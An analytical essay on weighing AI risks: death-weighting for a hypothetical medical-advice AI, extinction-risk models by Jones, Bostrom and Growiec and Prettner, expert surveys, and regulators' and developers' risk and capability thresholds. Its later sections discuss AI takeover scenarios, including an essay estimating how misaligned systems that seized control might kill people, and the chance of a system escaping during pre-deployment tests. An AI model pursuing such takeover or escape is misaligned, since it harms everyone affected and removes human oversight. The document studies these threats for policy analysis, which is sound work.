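If all users of the medical-advice system face the same risks, the system lowers each user's risk of death by 20 micromorts a year. A user who wants to survive has no reason to care whether a fatal mistake would be the system's or a doctor's. If an official with m = 2 rejects the system, every user faces a higher risk because of a distinction that none of them would make for themselves.

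Equal weight also avoids an odd result, in which the right decision depends on whether a country already has the system. With m = 2, a country without the system should refuse it, because the 300 deaths it would cause count as 600, more than the 500 it would prevent. A country that already has the system should keep it, because removal would cause 500 deaths, which count as 1,000, and prevent only 300. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) makes the general point that harm is always relative to a reference policy.

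If the baseline changes with every comparison, the ranking can become circular. Sawant and Stensrud construct a case with three options for tuberculosis: no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. They use this to argue for ranking treatments by average utility. The circle disappears if every comparison uses the same baseline, so the case counts against shifting baselines more than against m itself. Someone who believes that causing death is worse than allowing it will also accept that history matters, because history determines what counts as an act.

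### Doing harm and allowing it

The most familiar argument for giving more weight to deaths the system causes is that killing someone is worse than letting someone die. Beckers and colleagues use a well-known case in which five hospital patients will die without transplants and a healthy man is walking past. Counting lives favours killing him for his organs. But if the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, taking his organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

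Almost everyone agrees that killing Billy would be wrong. If that judgment came only from giving extra weight to caused deaths, m would have to be at least 5, and the medical-advice system would fail by a wide margin. But the surgeons would choose Billy, kill him deliberately and use his body to save the others. The advice system's victims die by mistake, and their deaths don't help to save anyone. The case is therefore good evidence against using people in that way, but weak evidence about how to weigh accidental deaths.

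Someone who gives extra weight to deaths the system causes has to give the same weight to deaths doctors cause. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug has harmed the patient, and if the government runs the hospitals, it bears some responsibility too. Suppose doctors' harmful treatment causes 400 of the 1,000 misdiagnosis deaths, and the system prevents half of these and half of the other 600 but causes 300 new deaths. If a caused death counts m times as much as any other, the weighted total is 600 + 400m without the system and 300 + 500m with it, so deployment is better as long as m is below 3.

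### Consent

Howard's principle that nobody may impose a large risk on others without their consent suggests that a death's weight should depend on whether the victim accepted the risk. The death of a patient who knew the system's record and chose to use it might count once, and the death of a patient whose hospital used it without telling him might count m times. If 100 of the 300 deaths the system causes are in the second group, the system passes as long as m is below 3.

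One reply is that nobody consented to the existing risks either. Patients don't agree to a doctor's misdiagnosis, and refusing the system leaves them exposed to it. Requiring everyone's agreement would also let one person block a change that protects millions. The reply is strong when the system lowers each person's risk, but it doesn't excuse hiding the system from patients who could easily have been asked.

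Some philosophers think that consent protects a right that no benefit to others can outweigh. Shrader-Frechette (2005), in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, discusses Alan Gewirth's view that people have a right not to be caused to contract cancer. She replies that risk-cost-benefit analysis can respect such rights, because an analyst can exclude an option before the calculation starts. She also reports that Keeney suggested to her that an analyst could give any outcome that violates a right a value of negative infinity. This works for a deliberate killing that the government can rule out, but not for accidental deaths, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of such an outcome has an expected value of negative infinity. The rule would reject every hospital, road and medicine, as well as the baseline.

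### People who bear the risk without the benefit

The argument that every user would choose the system fails if the risks are unequal. Suppose 4 million of the users live in the countryside, far from a good doctor, and 6 million live in cities.

| | Deaths without the system | Prevented | Caused | Deaths with the system | Yearly risk per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside | 800 | 480 | 120 | 440 | falls from 200 to 110 |
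| Cities | 200 | 20 | 180 | 360 | rises from 33 to 60 |

The total still falls from 1,000 to 800, but people in cities would be foolish to agree. Shrader-Frechette describes a standard defence of adding up gains and losses, that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and leave everyone better off. Critics point out that the calculation ignores who actually receives the gains. The defence is especially weak when the losses are deaths, because nobody can compensate the dead. Shrader-Frechette suggests that analysts assign a higher cost to risks that fall unfairly, which in this example would mean a higher m for deaths in the cities.

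If the government can choose who uses the system, though, limiting its use is a better remedy than adding a weight. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* recommends asking which groups should receive an intervention first, since a policy for a whole population will almost inevitably harm someone. If the country offers the system only in the countryside, expected deaths fall to 640, and the system passes as long as m is below 4. The weighted and unweighted counts then favour the same policy.

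Pedestrians cannot opt out of the risk from driverless cars, and many of them will never ride in one. But they already face a risk from human drivers. If driverless cars hit fewer pedestrians, pedestrians benefit too, and the complaint that they bear a risk for other people's convenience is much weaker. A regulator can check whether they do by counting injuries to people outside the cars separately from injuries to passengers.

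## What if the possible death toll includes everyone?

The case against delaying a useful system rested on the assumption that its worst failure was limited. In the worst year with the medical-advice system, the fictional country loses 20,600 people but survives. Some researchers think a far more capable AI system could kill everyone, because it might pursue goals its developers never intended and nobody would be able to stop it.

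About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing them all amounts to 82 million expected deaths. The medical-advice system saves 200 lives a year on average, so even a 1-in-41-million yearly chance of causing human extinction (200 divided by 8.2 billion) would cancel its benefit. No test could distinguish that chance from one in a billion. Most people would treat the chance as zero for software that only gives medical advice. They can't dismiss it as easily for a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, but such a system might also bring far larger benefits.

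### What the 82 million leaves out

A death toll includes only people who die, but extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. If 100 million people would otherwise be born each year for the next 10,000 years, a 1% chance of extinction would mean 10 billion fewer future lives on average, over a hundred times the 82 million expected deaths. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing those lives is a loss in the same sense as a death. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, while on an impersonal view possible future people count too.

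The value of a statistical life can't be scaled up to extinction, because it applies only to small risks. Multiplying $14.1 million by 8.2 billion people gives about $116 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. But Howard's 25-year-old priced risks of death in proportion to their size only up to 0.1%, so even a 1% risk is too large for this kind of multiplication.

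The baseline should also include ordinary deaths, because nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a century with or without AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts these at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The 82 million expected deaths therefore equal about 16 months of ordinary deaths. Over a long enough period, everyone now alive will die under either option, so the analyst has to compare how long and how well people live rather than how many die.

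### A rule for a single gamble

Let V₀ be the value of the future without the technology, V₁ its value with the technology if all goes well, and 0 the value of extinction. If the technology has a one-time chance δ (delta) of killing everyone, its expected value is (1 − δ) × V₁. That is more than V₀ only if:

δ < 1 − V₀ / V₁

A technology that would double the value of the future justifies a risk of up to 50%. One that would improve it by 5% justifies a risk of up to 4.8%.

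How much extinction risk is acceptable depends on whether the value of the future has a ceiling. If no future can be worth more than some maximum, a chooser should never accept a risk above 1 − V₀ / maximum, where V₀ is the value of the future without AI. Someone who thinks the future without AI would be 90% as good as the best possible future should refuse a risk above 10%, whatever the expected benefits of the technology. Without a ceiling, a large enough benefit can justify any risk short of certain extinction.

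### How much extra wealth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used this kind of reasoning to ask when faster economic growth would be worth a risk of extinction. He assumed that the value of a year of life depends on how much a person consumes:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

Here c is consumption, with today's American average set at 1, and γ (gamma) measures aversion to gambles over consumption. The higher γ is, the less an extra dollar adds to the life of someone already rich. The constant ū makes living better than being dead. Jones chose it so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, because Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

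With γ = 2, the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. An average American's year scores 6, doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. With γ = 1, which economists call log utility, the score is 6 + log c and has no upper limit.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year it runs. Society should keep running it as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption (10% growth divided by 1% risk). A year of life is worth six years' consumption at the start, and more as people get richer. With log utility, it reaches ten only after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of 4%, and with γ = 3, after less than two and a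 half years, at a risk of 2%.

The one-in-three result is sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is only five, and a year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start the AI, even with log utility. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off, so the result is not advice to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

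His second model uses the rule for a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With γ = 2 and his discount rate, that future is worth 325 on his scale. A future with 10% growth is worth about 341.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325 / 341.7, or 4.9%.

| Aversion to gambles over consumption (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
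|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk. People already get 6 out of a possible 7 points from each year of life, and ordinary growth would provide half of the remaining gain without AI. Halving the death rate justifies far more risk because it adds whole years of life, each worth nearly the full 7 points. For anyone with γ of 2 or more, the case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth. Jones assumed that the AI would halve the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, but did not estimate how likely that is.

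Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowered the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ = 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stayed the same length, because more was at stake. If the death rate also halved, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure assumes a constant birth rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with the same number of births every year, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%.

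The γ in this model describes attitudes to consumption, but Jones's planner is risk neutral about deaths and treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this, and that taking their view could lower the acceptable risk. They have a good reason to reject it, since the surviving 90% could have descendants and rebuild, which is impossible after extinction.

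### Would repeated gambles end in ruin?

A society that keeps accepting small risks of extinction may eventually die out. If it accepted fifty separate 5% risks, it would have only about an 8% chance of surviving them all. This is a serious objection to using the rule more than once, but a ceiling on value partly answers it.

Each time society follows the rule, its chance of surviving that gamble must be more than the old value of the future divided by the new one. Multiplying these fractions cancels every value except the first and the last. If the value starts at 6 and can never exceed 7, the chance of surviving the whole series is at least 6/7, or about 86%, however many gambles society takes. People should accept less risk for further wealth as they become richer.

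Without a ceiling, the objection succeeds. A society that could double the value of its future again and again would accept an almost 50% risk of extinction each time. After ten gambles, it would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of still existing, and the rule would require it to gamble again.

The ceiling also doesn't protect against a danger that society can't switch off. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that any constant yearly chance of extinction, however small, eventually makes extinction certain. At 1% a year, humanity would last 100 years on average. They therefore model AI systems that seem safe at first and turn dangerous decades later, as well as systems that kill everyone at once. They find that, under their preferred assumptions, a planner should never build the system if the danger keeps rising as the economy grows and nobody reduces it.

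### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die soon. The operation might kill the patient today, but refusing it isn't safe either. He thinks the comparison to Russian roulette uses the wrong baseline, because it assumes we would be safe without advanced AI.

He measures the value of the future in years of life for people who already exist. Without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, he assumes that they have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching the system therefore lengthens the average life if:

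(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk of extinction below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33% (1 − 40/60).

The 97% limit assumes that every extra year is equally valuable. Bostrom relaxes that assumption in later models, one of which discounts future years at 3% a year. With constant death rates, that discount alone reduces the limit to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. He also allows for people who value the first extra decades more than the last, but the curve he uses is nearly straight. It implies that a person would accept up to a 40% chance of dying today to double her remaining life, which many people would call reckless. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 should accept no more than a 50% risk of death to get them.

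### How long should they wait?

Developers can usually launch later instead of now. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year. Suppose the risk of extinction at launch is 20%. A year's delay gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that has an 80% chance of success, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points or more.

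If the risk started at 20% and safety research reduced it by a quarter each year, the best delay on this measure would be a little over three years, and the risk at launch would still be almost 8%. Bostrom's own models also usually favour delays of less than ten years. Waiting is least useful when safety research is very slow, because the risk barely falls, or very fast, because the risk soon becomes small.

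Suppose the chooser cares only about humanity's long-term survival and puts the yearly chance of extinction from other dangers at 0.1%. With the same safety research, the best delay is about 14 years, and the risk at launch is about 0.35%. The difference comes entirely from whose interests count. Bostrom limits his argument to people alive now and leaves the impersonal view for later work, so his conclusion doesn't settle the question for anyone who thinks future generations count. In a 2003 paper, he showed that very long delays can be best on the impersonal view if they make extinction less likely.

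He also recommends developing the dangerous system quickly but pausing before full deployment, because he expects safety research to progress fastest in the first months after developers build the system. Researchers can then examine it, run it under restrictions and perhaps use it to help with the research, whereas before it exists they have to guess how it will work. The plan depends on the developers being able to hold back a finished system while competitors catch up, and on the system not escaping during the tests.

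Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by driving AI development into secret military programmes or by lasting forever. He does not claim that his models imply a particular policy.

The people Bostrom argues against start from different probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) because they regard extinction as almost certain. Bostrom's simplest rule would lead to the same conclusion if the probability of extinction were above 97%. At lower probabilities, the disagreement is mostly about values and the baseline.

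Bostrom's baseline is the weaker part of his argument. If ordinary medical research slowed ageing, perhaps with the help of narrower AI systems, people could wait for a safer superintelligence and still live to benefit from it. Bostrom accepts this, and says that if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay might cause no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would now. A government that believes AI can transform medicine should therefore ask how much of that benefit requires the dangerous system.

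The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. Unlike a heart patient choosing her own operation, whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for 8.2 billion people with different interests. At a 20% risk of extinction, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should want the launch now unless a year's delay would reduce the risk by about eight percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old should want to wait a year for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point. Bostrom points out that poor and sick people have less to lose from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually shorten the delay. But nobody has asked poor and sick people whether they agree, and Howard's principle of consent applies to them too.

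### What would people pay to avoid extinction?

Growiec and Prettner use a model similar to Jones's but reach a far more cautious conclusion. They assume that AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, discount the future at 3%, and set risk aversion over consumption at 1.5, between Jones's log utility and his γ = 2. A planner with these preferences should accept at most a 0.28% immediate risk of extinction. With log utility, the limit rises to about 45%.

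Growiec and Prettner's acceptable risk is only 0.28% mostly because they assume life is already worth so much. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. On their curve, life is already 99.5% as good as it could ever be, so no benefit could justify a risk of more than about 0.5%. Their assumptions value a year of life at about 430 years' consumption, or $17 million for an average American. Jones used six years' consumption, and the Department of Health and Human Services' figure of $611,000 equals about 15 years' consumption. Using Jones's value of life with their other assumptions raises the acceptable risk to about 16%. Their warning that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends on a value of life far above what people's choices suggest.

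Discounting also has the strange implication that the same planner would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years later. At a 3% discount rate, everything that happens after 196 years has about 0.28% of its full weight, so certain extinction then is as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction today. Anyone who thinks people born in two centuries matter as much as people alive now should reject that equivalence.

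Growiec and Prettner also asked how much consumption society would give up to remove the danger if it couldn't stop AI development. With log utility, it would give up 87.5% every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If the chance were 1%, with another 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, it would give up about 25%. They conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe.

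That conclusion is plausible, but the sacrifice is less drastic than the percentages suggest, because society would be giving up a share of an economy growing by 30% a year. After about seven years, the remaining eighth would be larger than everything people consume today. The figures also show what it would be worth paying to remove the whole danger for certain, which no available measure would do. To decide on a budget, a government needs to know how much the next billion dollars of safety research would reduce the risk.

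### What the experts were asked

The calculation also needs a probability, which the largest recent survey doesn't provide. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

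The experts judged severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and then assuming that those groups took practical, cost-effective precautions.

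| Risk | Average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, it stayed above 10% for five and above 5% for all 24.

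These estimates include catastrophes far smaller than human extinction. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. At $14.1 million per statistical life, $100 billion is equivalent to only about 7,100 deaths, so the financial threshold is far lower than the one for deaths. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. An analyst who put 21.5% into Jones's rule would be treating such events as human extinction.

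The intervals show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not a range that probably contains the true risk. Readers also can't add up the 24 chances to get an overall risk, because the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would occur.

The choice of experts probably raised the estimates. They were specialists in AI risk, some had volunteered, and each rated the dangers they had chosen to study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting. In earlier forecasting tournaments, where an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

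### From a forecast to a decision

Individual guesses vary even more. Growiec and Prettner collected public estimates of "p(doom)", the informal name for the chance that AI destroys humanity. They range from less than 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and over 95% for Yudkowsky. To organise the disagreement, they split the probability into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

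Here p₁ is the chance that somebody builds AI able to do all human work, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions. The third, p₃, is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. If its goals are good at first, p₄ is the chance that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Someone who puts all four at 50% gets 12.5% for goals that conflict from the start and 6.25% for goals that go wrong later, or about 19% in total.

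A forecast like that is too low for a government deciding whether to build the system, because it includes a 50% chance that nobody builds it. If the government decides to go ahead, p₁ is 1 and the same person's estimate doubles to 37.5%. Published forecasts of extinction by a given date have the same problem, especially those from forecasters who think the technology is a long way off.

The formula also counts every takeover by an AI with bad goals as doom. The online essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputes this. It estimates that such a takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

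The essay argues that AI systems that controlled the world and didn't care about people at all would probably kill them as a side effect of building factories and power plants everywhere. But keeping people alive would delay this expansion by perhaps a month, which would lose the systems less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space, so even a very slight concern for humans might be enough to save them. The essay puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%, and adds smaller chances that the systems kill everyone to secure their power or because they want people dead.

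One reader objected that a billionth of the resources is still an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI with a slight preference for saving humans might likewise always prefer to use the galaxy for something else. The essay's author replied that slight caring can mean a willingness to give up a little, and that most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reply shows that such a motive is possible, but gives little reason to expect it in a machine. The estimates are speculative, as the essay acknowledges.

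Survivors can still change the result. Suppose a takeover kills half of humanity and the rest live as well as they would have without AI. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and 10% growth, the highest acceptable chance of a takeover would rise from 4.9% to about 9%. It would stay at 4.9% if the survivors' lives were worth nothing to them. For someone who cares mainly about what humanity could become, a takeover that spares everyone may be almost as bad as extinction, because people would never control their future again.

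### The same risk, different verdicts

The table compares each limit on acceptable risk with four possible chances of extinction if the system is deployed. The first is the estimate that Growiec and Prettner attribute to "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk | 0.38% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
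| Jones, γ = 3, 10% growth | 1.9% | deploy | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | deploy | deploy | refuse | refuse |
| Jones, γ = 2, death rate also halved | 29% | deploy | deploy | deploy | refuse |
| Bostrom, 20 extra years of life | 33% | deploy | deploy | deploy | refuse |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life | 97% | deploy | deploy | deploy | deploy |

At a 10% risk, the verdict depends mainly on whether AI would greatly lengthen lives. That is a factual question about medicine, and researchers can gather evidence on it before anyone takes the risk. More research won't settle whether to count future generations or only people alive now, because that isn't a factual question.

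Uncertainty about the risk can also be a reason to wait. Suppose a government thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 0.01% or 50%. For a single irreversible decision, only the average of 25% matters. With γ = 2 and a halved death rate, the future is worth 325 on Jones's scale without the AI and 458 with it if all goes well. Deploying at once is therefore worth about 343, so the government should prefer it to never building the system. But if a year of testing could reveal the true risk, the government could deploy only in the safe case, which is worth about 390 even after allowing for the delay. With Bostrom's 1,400-year lives, however, the government would deploy even at a 50% risk, so a test that revealed the risk without reducing it would not change the decision, and people would die during the year it took.

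## What rules do developers and regulators use instead?

The conclusions about extinction depended on values and probabilities that people may dispute for decades, but regulators have to decide sooner. Most safety regulators set a risk threshold, a limit on estimated risk above which they forbid an activity, rather than score every option on a utility scale.

Weighing harms against benefits means comparing the medical-advice system with the alternatives and picking the best. Someone who applies a threshold looks only at the system's own risk, so they may reject a system that would save lives on balance or approve one that helps nobody.

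### Limits on one person's risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the British nuclear industry as an example. A risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

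According to the consultancy Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, an operator may exceed the upper limit if it can make an extremely robust ALARP case, and the regulator renamed its basic safety "limits" as "levels".

With the 10 million users assumed earlier, the medical-advice system adds 30 micromorts a year to each user's risk. That falls between the two British figures, so the country could allow the system once the company had taken every reasonable precaution. The regulator would count the 30 micromorts that the system adds but ignore the 50 that it removes. Misdiagnosis by doctors already exposes each person to 100 micromorts a year, which is the upper limit.

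### Charts of frequency against deaths

A limit on each person's risk treats the shared fault like 200 unconnected deaths a year. Many regulators therefore set a second limit for accidents that kill several people at once, and often show it on a frequency-number chart, or F-N chart. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N. The vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both axes rise in multiples of ten, and the limit is a line that slopes downwards:

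F = C / N^a

*C* sets the height of the line and *a* sets its steepness. With *a* = 1, an accident ten times as large has to be ten times as rare. With *a* = 2, it has to be a hundred times as rare, which builds in catastrophe aversion.

In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed one point on such a line for a major industrial site. It would not tolerate a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 of an accident that killed 50 or more people. The table extends two lines from that point.

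| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly chance, a = 1 | Highest yearly chance, a = 2 | Chance with the medical-advice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100 |
| 20,000 or more | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 100 |

The last column doesn't change because an accident that kills 20,000 people also kills at least 50. The system fails everywhere. A limit based on expected deaths would let the country accept up to a 2% yearly chance of the fault, 40,000 times what even the gentler line allows.

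But a limit meant for one factory is unfair when applied to a whole country's medical advice. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit should be looser when it covers more of the total risk. American regulators of rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the sum of the old limits.

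Regulators disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, but an AI regulator would first have to decide which limits to copy.

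Frequency can also be paired with harms other than deaths. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets a similar limit for radiation, in steps. Outside a nuclear site, the basic level is a dose of 1 millisievert for faults that start more than once in 1,000 years, 10 millisieverts for faults that start between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 for rarer ones. A regulator could do the same for AI with financial losses or days without electricity.

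### Should AI developers have risk thresholds?

A company that releases a powerful model accepts some risk on everyone's behalf. Koessler and colleagues want the company to write down how much risk is acceptable before it sees the estimate, because afterwards it will be tempted to call any estimate acceptable. Measuring different dangers in the same unit would also reveal inconsistent spending on safety, for example if a company tolerates a much higher chance of a deadly cyberattack than of an equally deadly biological attack.

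A limit on risk also lets the company choose its safety measures, so the rule doesn't go out of date when someone invents a better measure.

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. A company would need about 30,000 years of operation without a fault to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the fault has a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by combining the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have few such rates. A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, which makes it harder for any one assessor to skew the overall estimate.

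Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should for now "inform" decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. This is sensible while the risk estimates are so poor. But a threshold protects the public very little if only the company's own managers learn that it has been exceeded and they may go ahead anyway. Koessler and colleagues also mention giving the regulator a veto, which would protect the public better.

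### Capability thresholds

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI says it will not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and will halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

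A model's abilities are easier to measure than its risks. Testers can check whether volunteers do better at a laboratory task with the model than without it, but they can't tell from the result how many people would use the model to do harm. Some laws use an even rougher measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Koessler and colleagues consider this figure useful only for deciding which models to examine.

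They recommend working backwards from a risk threshold to a capability threshold. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding without AI, so the total chance is about 1 in 10,000 a year. The government allows a new model to add at most 1 in 1,000 to that total. The capability threshold is then an 11-fold increase in each person's chance of success. If safeguards prevent 90% of these people from using the model, the threshold rises to 101-fold. If 1,000 people try instead of 100, without safeguards, it falls to 2-fold.

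These numbers are invented, but a developer that skips the calculation doesn't know how much risk its threshold allows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review covering the most capable general-purpose models, similarly argues that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors such as who might attack. Such thresholds are also a poor fit for harms that testing the model can't reveal, such as violations of people's rights.

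The review finds that developers tend to judge each danger separately, without saying how much total risk they would accept. If ten independent dangers each fall just below a limit of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 1 in 100. A single limit on total risk, like the rocket regulators', would prevent this, but deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy are hard to add together.

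Ziosi and colleagues also complain that developers often leave out a safety margin. OpenAI promised one the month after the review, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the company, which is right when the company knows the most about the model.

### How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

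The calculation for the biological weapon set a limit on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this kind of limit for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks. They want the increase stated as an absolute number, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common danger, such as heart disease, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

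*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the baseline using historical frequencies, case studies and expert reviewers. According to the paper, this doesn't work in the same way for loss of control over an AI system, because there is no comparable risk without AI.

Companies choose different baselines, and the choice can determine whether a model passes. OpenAI measures how much its models help with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. Other developers use their own previous model or a competitor's, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

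Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1% without AI, and a rule allows a model's release only if it would leave that chance at most 0.1 percentage points above a baseline. Developers seek to release ten models one after another, each of which would add 0.09 points. If the baseline is the risk just before each release, all ten pass, and the chance of an attack rises to 1.9%. If the baseline is a world without AI, the second model fails because it would bring the total increase to 0.18 points.

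Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" and warns that the total risk could grow exponentially. For example, if each release is allowed to increase the existing risk by 10%, 20 releases can make the risk almost seven times as high.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the opposite argument about models that anyone can download: releasing one adds very little risk if it can only do what other cheap tools already do. This is correct as a forecast for a single release, since refusing it would prevent almost no harm. But if every company excuses its own model by pointing to the others, nobody is responsible for the total risk. A regulator therefore needs one limit for each release and another for the whole industry.

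A moving baseline can also make things safer. Under a European transport principle called GAMAB, a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing one, so the accepted level of risk can fall but never rise. A rival medical-advice system with 900 expected deaths a year would pass in a country that still relies on doctors, where 1,000 deaths are expected, but fail in one that already has the first system, where 800 are expected.

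### What the numbers of deaths in AI rules mean

Several laws and company policies on AI mention a number of deaths. This number usually only defines what counts as a catastrophe, not how many people an AI system is allowed to kill.

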